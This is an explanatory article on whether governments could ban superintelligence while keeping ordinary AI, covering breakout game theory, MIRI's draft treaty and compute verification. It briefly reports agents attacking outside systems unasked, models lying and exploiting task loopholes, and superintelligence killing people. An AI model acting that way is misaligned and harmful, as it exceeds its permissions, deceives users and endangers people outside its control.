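# Could the world stop short of superintelligence and keep ordinary AI?

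## What stopping short of superintelligence would mean

Artificial superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. A growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to forbid it while people keep using more limited AI. People disagree about whether the world could reach and maintain that state. Some expect any halt to break down, while others expect it to hold for a few years or for as long as people want it. Some fear that enforcing a halt would require a dictatorship or that it would strengthen existing ones.

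### Superintelligence, ordinary AI and compute

Definitions of superintelligence differ in ways that matter for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a prohibition, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lowers the bar to "most" tasks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence as systems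 substantially smarter than humans in all of them.

The blogger Scott Alexander uses a finer scale in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A higher level is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though perhaps with a separate system for each field. A still higher level is AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. Alexander's median guess is that the genius level arrives four years after AGI and the century-in-a-year level ten years after AGI. A stop could aim at any of these levels, and a higher one would let the world keep more AI.

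In this debate, ordinary AI means any useful AI short of superintelligence, from chatbots to systems that match human experts. Nobody has settled where to draw the line, and some proposals would draw it well below superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, for example, want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

American official usage can also mislead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the executive branch must write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", an order in force since September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, including a spam filter.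 A ban on "Super Intelligence" in this sense would be a ban on AI, which hardly anyone proposes.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Training produces a new model and takes far more compute than running a finished model on a single task. Training a frontier model requires thousands of costly, specialised chips, which is why most plans for a stop begin with chips. But better algorithms and data also let developers get a more capable model from the same compute, so a cap on compute alone would slow progress without ending it.

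### AI that builds AI

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. They thought of a change to the training method, wrote the code, ran an experiment and kept the change if it helped. Once AI can do these jobs, each improvement also makes it a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner. If each round is shorter than the last, progress speeds up even without more staff, and the extreme case is called an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues think such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

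The loop in which AI speeds up AI research might also stall, because experiments need compute, and a million AIs doing research with too few chips would spend much of their time waiting. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the speed of this process is one of the biggest unknowns in his own forecast, and he thinks nobody else knows it either. The loop matters for a stop because someone who cheats could use the ordinary AI that everyone keeps to do the research needed for superintelligence.

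As of December 2026, that loop has begun. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The leading systems also act in the world as agents, sometimes in large groups. In one test that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei described AI as passing human ability "in domain after domain". Superintelligence in the full sense remains hypothetical, but some industry figures, including Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, say it is coming soon.

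### Slowing, pausing and banning

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The term covers four policies that people often conflate in public debate.

The mildest version is slower progress. Amodei wants companies to take longer over each generation of models so that safety work can keep up. He says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar approach in November 2026, with agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and safeguards in place before each step up.

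Some pauses have an end date. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks that letter came too early, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. His company has since delayed a training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A known drawback of pauses is overhang, in which chips and ideas pile up unused and progress jumps when the pause ends.

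A ban until conditions are met has no set end date. It lasts until somebody shows that the danger has passed, which might take decades, as Scher and colleagues expect of their draft treaty. A permanent stop has no conditions for lifting it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill of that kind in September 2026, which would also create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders asked for two of the four policies together, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

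Others would use the policies in sequence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for an immediate American pause on AI research and development, partly to show China that the US is serious, followed by a negotiated slowdown lasting many years.

Only the last two policies, the conditional ban and the permanent ban, aim for a world in which everyone has stopped pursuing superintelligence and ordinary AI stays in use. While in force, the two bans look much the same from outside. But they may encourage different behaviour, because a government that expects a ban to be lifted has a reason to keep its researchers and chips ready to resume.

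### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It sets no timetable and does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

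The first signatories were an unusual mixture that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. A stored copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures. The signatories do not all want the same thing. Bengio spoke at the launch of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures.

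A poll of Americans released with the statement found that 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, preferred to say that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the unregulated status quo, but opposing the status quo is a much weaker position than opposing the race.

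Critics, including the policy writer Dean Ball, complained that the statement did not say how a moratorium would work. Alexander and others replied, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Within weeks, Scher and colleagues did so in a draft treaty, which they present as an example of what the prohibition could look like in practice.

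### Those who see nothing to stop

Some people think the whole discussion rests on a confusion. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, made this case in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in July 2026. He argues that intelligence is a judgement more like beauty than a quantity like weight. It covers many separate abilities, some of which nobody can measure, and passing the bar exam does not make a machine a lawyer. In his view, self-improvement also has limits. A programmer can cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. Kaplan adds that computers have no goals beyond those people give them.

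Kaplan argues that no test separates today's AI from superintelligence, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related work and pull the leading systems off the market, which would end ordinary AI too. He would instead regulate what people do with AI.

Other sceptics accept the concept of superintelligence but think it is far off. Alexander lists their better reasons. There is less training data at the top of the human range than in the middle, AI may need a kind of continuous learning that present designs lack, and a shortage of compute around 2028 could slow progress. He puts the chance of AGI by 2034 at 50%, and the chance that it arrives only after 2045 at 25%.

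Kaplan's point about drafting is serious, and every treaty proposal has to deal with it. Scher and colleagues try to get round it by limiting things that inspectors can count, such as training compute, so that nobody has to measure intelligence. The browser example is weaker because it shows only that improvement has a ceiling, which could lie far above human ability, as it did in chess. The speed-up that Amodei describes is evidence against the claim that superintelligence is remote, but does not refute it. If superintelligence is remote, a stop would be easy to keep and would achieve little, and its downside would be whatever useful research it blocked by mistake.

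### What would make a stop stable

Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back from superintelligence or race for it. There are four possible results.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | Both keep ordinary AI, and neither faces a rival's superintelligence | B may get there first, and A is left behind |
| **A races** | A may get there first, and B is left behind | Both race, and each has less time for safety |

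An equilibrium is a cell in this table where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Which cells are equilibria depends on how the two sides rank the outcomes. If each side likes racing alone best, then mutual restraint, then a mutual race, and being left behind least, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint, the top left cell.

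Suppose instead that each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, perhaps because it doubts that it could control what it built. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria, so each side does what it expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement about a stop is over which of these two games the great powers are in.

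Even in the more favorable game, a stop could meet the textbook definition and still collapse within a year. To last, it has to pass three tests.

Whether a party would gain by leaving the agreement on its own depends only partly on the value of reaching superintelligence first. A breakout, in which one party resumes the push toward superintelligence, usually in secret, benefits that party only if it succeeds before the others can react. The time they have to notice and respond is the response window. If the window is long and the response would be harsh, even a government that badly wants to be first may do better to stay in the agreement.

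Mutual restraint would need to be able to recover from accidents and false alarms. Data centres serve many purposes, as Kaplan points out, and a satellite photograph of a new one does not show whether it will train an AI or stream films. A developer could also cross the line by accident, because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before dangerous abilities appear. In a stag hunt, believing that the other side has left is a reason to leave. An unfounded rumour can therefore do as much harm as a real breach unless the parties can check it quickly and have a way to return to restraint.

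Finally, a stop would have to survive changes in technology and government. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that new methods could weaken it. Politics changes even faster, and one election could undo a stop that an earlier one made possible. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the Trump administration promotes AI under its new name, while Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January 2027.

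### Who would have to stop

Stopping would start with a few companies. When the White House announced a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, the executives present came from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). By Amodei's account, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stopped alone, another would soon take its place. The American government could in principle halt them all together.

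That would leave China, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join under the influence of the two powers, some for security and access to AI infrastructure, and others under threat of sanctions.

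Small groups cannot afford a frontier training run today, but better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability. This is why Alexander doubts a full stop more than he doubts a slowdown. He thinks a group outside the control of both the US and Chinese governments could eventually race ahead by itself.

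## The case that any stop would unravel

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called hopes for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" and wrote that if the race to superintelligence is close, any arms control equilibrium "seems extremely unstable", at least in the early phase. The chapter predates the campaign for a ban, and some of its material on Chinese AI is out of date, but people who expect a stop to collapse still reason much as he did.

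### Aschenbrenner's breakout argument

Aschenbrenner starts with the military advantage superintelligence would bring. He expects it to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, who could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

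He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines that are now hidden, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

He then argues that a much shorter lead might be enough, and that a country that fell months behind might never catch up. In an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The leader might be able to use the first superhuman systems before spreading them through its economy, for example to shut down an opponent's forces by hacking.

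Under these conditions, a treaty would leave each side close to superintelligence. A government could secretly restart the intelligence explosion and finish before anyone reacted, which is what Aschenbrenner means when he says breakout is too easy. Each government would know that its rival could do the same, so even one that didn't want to cheat would have a reason to move first. He adds that leaders who take AI seriously enough to want a safety treaty will also see how much they could gain by breaking it.

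Some simple arithmetic shows why inspections that would do for other treaties might not do here. Let *p* be the chance that a secret project finishes before the others stop it, *W* what the cheat gains by winning, and *C* what it loses if caught. Leaving aside the risk that the winner loses control of its own AI, cheating pays when

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the prize is worth 100 times the penalty, cheating is worth the risk whenever the chance of success is above about 1%. Inspectors who caught 98 out of 100 cheats would still not deter anyone who weighed the risk this way.

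Aschenbrenner accepts that arms control has sometimes worked, and he explains in a footnote why he thinks AI is different. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so the balance would have survived if either had rushed to build more or if a small country had built a few. In a world with no warheads, the first country to build a handful would be far more powerful than the rest. He compares AI disarmament to this second case, and notes that arms limits have also failed when technology was changing fast, as after the First World War.

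The nuclear comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that the other parties could restart once they noticed a breach, because a stop that kept ordinary AI would also keep data centres and researchers. The cheat's head start would be roughly as long as the breach went unnoticed. This is reassuring only if a country can survive being a few months behind, which Aschenbrenner doubts.

He would support an agreement with China, but he wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years first, use some of that time to work on safety, and offer the deal once it is clear who will win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. This agreement would be stable because one side had already won, so it does not help anyone who wants the world to stop short of superintelligence.

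### What he and others have argued since

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, and his timetable has become more definite. In a letter to investors in November 2026, he forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He expects roughly three years' worth of progress in 2027 alone (Faisal, 2026, *AI Is Now Building Itself*). He also projects that Anthropic's model Claude will fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, though he concedes that he assumed this curve and did not fit it to data, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026, *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入*).

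If he is right, a breakout could be very fast, because anyone who cheated would hardly need human researchers. But he has a financial stake in the forecast. His fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, and the fund lost 65% of its value in the third quarter of 2026.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the forecasts in his original 2024 essay, finds that those about computing and energy have held up much better than the political ones. He expected Washington to treat AI as a matter of national survival, but it has loosened export controls and allowed commercial deals. A government that believed a few months' lead would settle the fate of the world would probably not allow chip sales to its rivals, so Washington either does not believe this yet or is acting against its own beliefs.

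In 2026 the writer Hunter Ash made a sharper version of the argument, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length and then disputes. Ash argues that mutual deterrence depends on countries being able to build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building an AGI is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival secretly builds an AGI that obeys its makers, he argues, the other side has already lost and cannot respond by starting to build its own. Ash does not support the AI safety movement, but he is arguing from its assumptions about how powerful AI would be. He allows that the reasoning would fail if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

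### Rival companies

The same logic applies among companies. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the petition's wording. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies want a neutral, government-backed scheme that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once.

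Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it became the first leading developer to call for a coordinated pause mechanism. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. Within a day in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of them, had publicly opposed slowing down.

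It is convenient for a company to say it would stop if the others did, because that commits it to nothing until they agree. A lot of money is also at stake, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI. Still, a government can impose the same rule on all the companies, and countries have no equivalent. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult today and would need the government's help.

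### Rival states and Amodei's condition

The United States and China answer to no higher authority. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Washington may lose its advantage in the most important technology of the century if American companies slow down while China carries on. Wagman adds that Beijing has every reason to break its word if it holds its companies back while suspecting that American ones are secretly advancing.

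Anthropic set out the American side of this fear in a policy paper, *2028* (2026), which argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations, so the US and its allies must stay ahead. The historian Niall Ferguson surveyed the field in June and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

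Amodei's position has become clearer over the past few weeks. In November he rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. On 6 December he said he would support one on a condition, which *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. He opposed a pause by the United States alone. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try", according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026).

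The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a freeze that bound China would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave mostly the doubt that anyone could arrange it. Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic, with democracies restraining China through export controls and better security, and China holding back somewhat because AI threatens the Communist Party's grip on power.

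One could dispute his condition by denying that China is close behind. The essay *America First* points out that the case for coordination rests on the idea that China could overtake the United States, and claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If so, the United States could slow down without anyone else's agreement. But that would work only while the gap lasted, and a lasting stop would eventually need China to take part. Lifland, who wants the United States to pause immediately, accepts this too. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

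### Those who never signed

Even if the two powers reached an agreement and kept it, a newcomer could start a crash programme while they held back. Aschenbrenner's footnote also covers this "rogue upstart". Such a country need not do all the work itself. He warns that North Korea or Iran might steal a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and all anyone needs to run the model. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers fear that Chinese models with published weights are closing the gap and putting advanced abilities beyond any one government's control.

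An outsider could threaten the agreement just by getting close to superintelligence. If the signatories saw this happening, each would have a reason to restart its own programme before the outsider finished, and each would know that the others were thinking the same. But this would probably happen more slowly than a breakout by a great power. If the next actor needs a couple of years to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the signatories would have some time to bring outsiders into the agreement or cut off their supply of chips.

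### The argument as premises

Put together, the case for unravelling depends on eight claims.

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains military and economic dominance over everyone else.
2. A lead of a few months is enough, and those behind cannot recover.
3. A party that breaks a stop can reach superintelligence within months.
4. The other parties would probably not notice in time.
5. If they did notice, they could not or would not prevent it.
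6. Each government would rather win alone than keep a lasting stop, even allowing for the danger of losing control of what it builds.
7. Each government believes that its rivals feel the same way.
8. Sooner or later, somebody outside the agreement will be able to build superintelligence, and the signatories will not prevent it.

Nearly all of these claims are empirical. Those about dominance, leads and speed are predictions about technology that nobody can test directly before superintelligence exists, although the current pace of AI research is some evidence. Whether a breach would be noticed and prevented depends on inspectors, spies and the willingness to use force, and governments have long experience of all three with other weapons. What governments believe about each other is also a matter of fact, but diplomacy can change it.

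The claim about what governments prefer is partly a value judgement, because it involves weighing dominance against disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this claim, arguing that a large enough risk of catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt.

The claims are not equally important, because a stop between the great powers could hold however large the prize was if the response window were long enough. Wagman therefore asks only that cheating be likely enough to be detected, and the consequences severe enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. This condition becomes harder to meet as the prize grows, and would be very hard to meet if Aschenbrenner is right about dominance.

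### Would a few months be enough?

The claim about months is the weakest of the eight. Aschenbrenner calls it only plausible, and only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The Gulf War does little to support it, because the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage in AI models is supposed to become military domination, when war also depends on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said that reaching the frontier first may also bring less economic benefit than people expect. Institutions will argue over how to adopt each new system and who is liable when it fails, and a country needs data centres and electricity to use a frontier model widely.

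Aschenbrenner would answer that hacking and small drone swarms need neither mass production nor wide adoption. But such an attack would have to disarm a nuclear power completely, at the first attempt and without a rehearsal. If a few submarines survived, the attacker could lose its own cities. A superintelligence might manage it, but a government would have to be very confident of that before attacking.

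A government might still fear that its rival would take the gamble, and that fear alone could break a stop. Yet the more firmly a country believes that a rival could defeat it with a few months' lead, the stronger its reason to attack the rival's data centres during those months. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous" and counts it among the dangers of the race. Others hope that the threat of attack could be a deterrent. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that China would sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If this is right, the prospect of a decisive lead would make cheating more tempting but also harder to get away with.

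## The case that a stop could hold as long as needed

Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as a prize. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group behind the draft treaty mentioned earlier, expects it to kill everyone, including the people who build it. If governments came to share that view, none would want to break a stop, because winning the race would kill their own people too.

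### Fear as the enforcer

MIRI's pessimism comes from the way companies make AI. Scher and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of weights that an automated training process sets, not on instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read a goal off these weights or write one into them. Developers have tried, without full success, to stop their models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

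A government that understood superintelligence would want a ban and would help to enforce it, according to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement cites North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. Governments take risks and start wars, it argues, but they "don't actively pursue their own destruction".

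The supplement allows that a reckless state might gamble if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It says the real odds are nothing like that. If a leader believed in those odds anyway, the supplement's case relies on other countries' fear to deter that leader. Suppose the United States, China, Russia and several other powers were convinced that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and made clear that they would defend themselves, by force if necessary. Even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them.

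In the earlier inequality, *W* was the value of winning. If winning means death, *W* is negative and a government never benefits from cheating, even if it is sure nobody will catch it. The world would then need inspectors only for governments that had misjudged the danger.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

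The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. The council could act only if both countries agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. It could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

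The main limits are expressed in FLOP and H100-equivalents. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
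| Permitted training with more than 10²² FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The 10²⁴ ceiling was low even in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 existing models exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

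The cluster limit supports the training limit. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be poorly suited to training a forbidden model. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no hobbyists would reach the limit. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and use only methods on an approved list.

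Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller clusters would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies make them. Normally, only countries in the agreement could buy chips. The council could also cap annual production to prevent anyone from stockpiling chips for a breakout.

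Much ordinary AI would remain available. People could keep using existing chatbots, and developers could build new systems for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars. Some of these systems could get permission to exceed the training ceiling. But general-purpose models would stop improving.

The permission to use all existing models rested on a judgement from August 2025 that those models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement is out of date if Amodei is right that AI is now drastically speeding up AI research. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once a model can automate AI research, inspectors have to monitor what people do with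 it as well as what they train, including on small clusters. A stop that began now would probably have to restrict more of today's AI than the 2025 draft did.

### Why research would have to stop too

Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips to train today, then at the slower rate a developer could train an equally capable model on 16 chips, in the same time, about six years from now. At the faster rate, that would be possible in about nineteen months.

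Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one advance, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. An entirely different approach to AI might need hardly any specialised chips.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on designing faster AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Each government would penalise violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite precedents such as American law, which has treated nuclear weapons information as restricted by default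 since 1946, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments.

Enforcement would be easier because the field is small. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check compliance. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best at finding secret projects, and he guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would stretch the six years above to about sixty, and the nineteen months to about sixteen years.

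But according to the same follow-up, about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and the draft lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A cheat would still struggle to tell which ideas were good, since many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The estimate of 1% to 10% also assumes that people do the research, but AI systems do not fear prison, and anyone with a capable model and hidden chips could run many copies of it. Scher says he is still uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

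### How it would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. The third stage would be for negotiating the limits and testing the inspection methods, and the fourth would bring the agreement itself. In the fifth, the world would work on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth it would build superintelligence.

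The draft sets no expiry date for the stop, but suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single project under global supervision. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

The draft leaves open who would decide that the world had met these conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set exact criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke would first impose limits for a fixed period, while a new organisation worked out what has to be true before development resumes. But companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the period preparing to race.

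A country could also leave early if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. Its former partners could still use force against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### What MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary but write that this "may not be practical". The two main threats they name are countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by states inside it. Leaders might one day have to either accept the risk that a hidden project succeeds or take the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning, so even MIRI's researchers think a stop could come under this kind of pressure.

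The draft also accepts that keeping ordinary AI makes a breakout faster. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps both because they are useful and, it argues, inspectors could track them.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was more cautious in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. He called the agreement a stopgap that might hold back frontier AI for 10 or 20 years, and said it was not the kind of thing that works for 50. He thinks somebody might eventually find a way to train a very powerful system on four desktop computers. The book's supplement gives a longer estimate, noting that the world has had eighty years since the atomic bomb and suggesting that as long again before superintelligence "might well be enough".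 If Bourgon is right, the stop would last as long as needed only if researchers learned to control superintelligence within about 20 years, and nobody knows whether they could.

### Would governments go on believing?

MIRI's argument depends on governments being very afraid. But to persuade readers, the draft mostly uses a less frightening figure, a 10% chance of extinction, which it attributes to many experts. In the survey it cites, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A 10% risk is not far from the 5% at which the book's supplement admits a reckless state might gamble. A government that believed the risk was 10% might well sign a treaty, but it would not be too afraid to cheat.

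Fear of superintelligence is also harder to create than fear of nuclear weapons. Bourgon concedes that the world learned about nuclear weapons by seeing two cities destroyed, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons also offered no economic benefits apart from nuclear power, while AI offers many.

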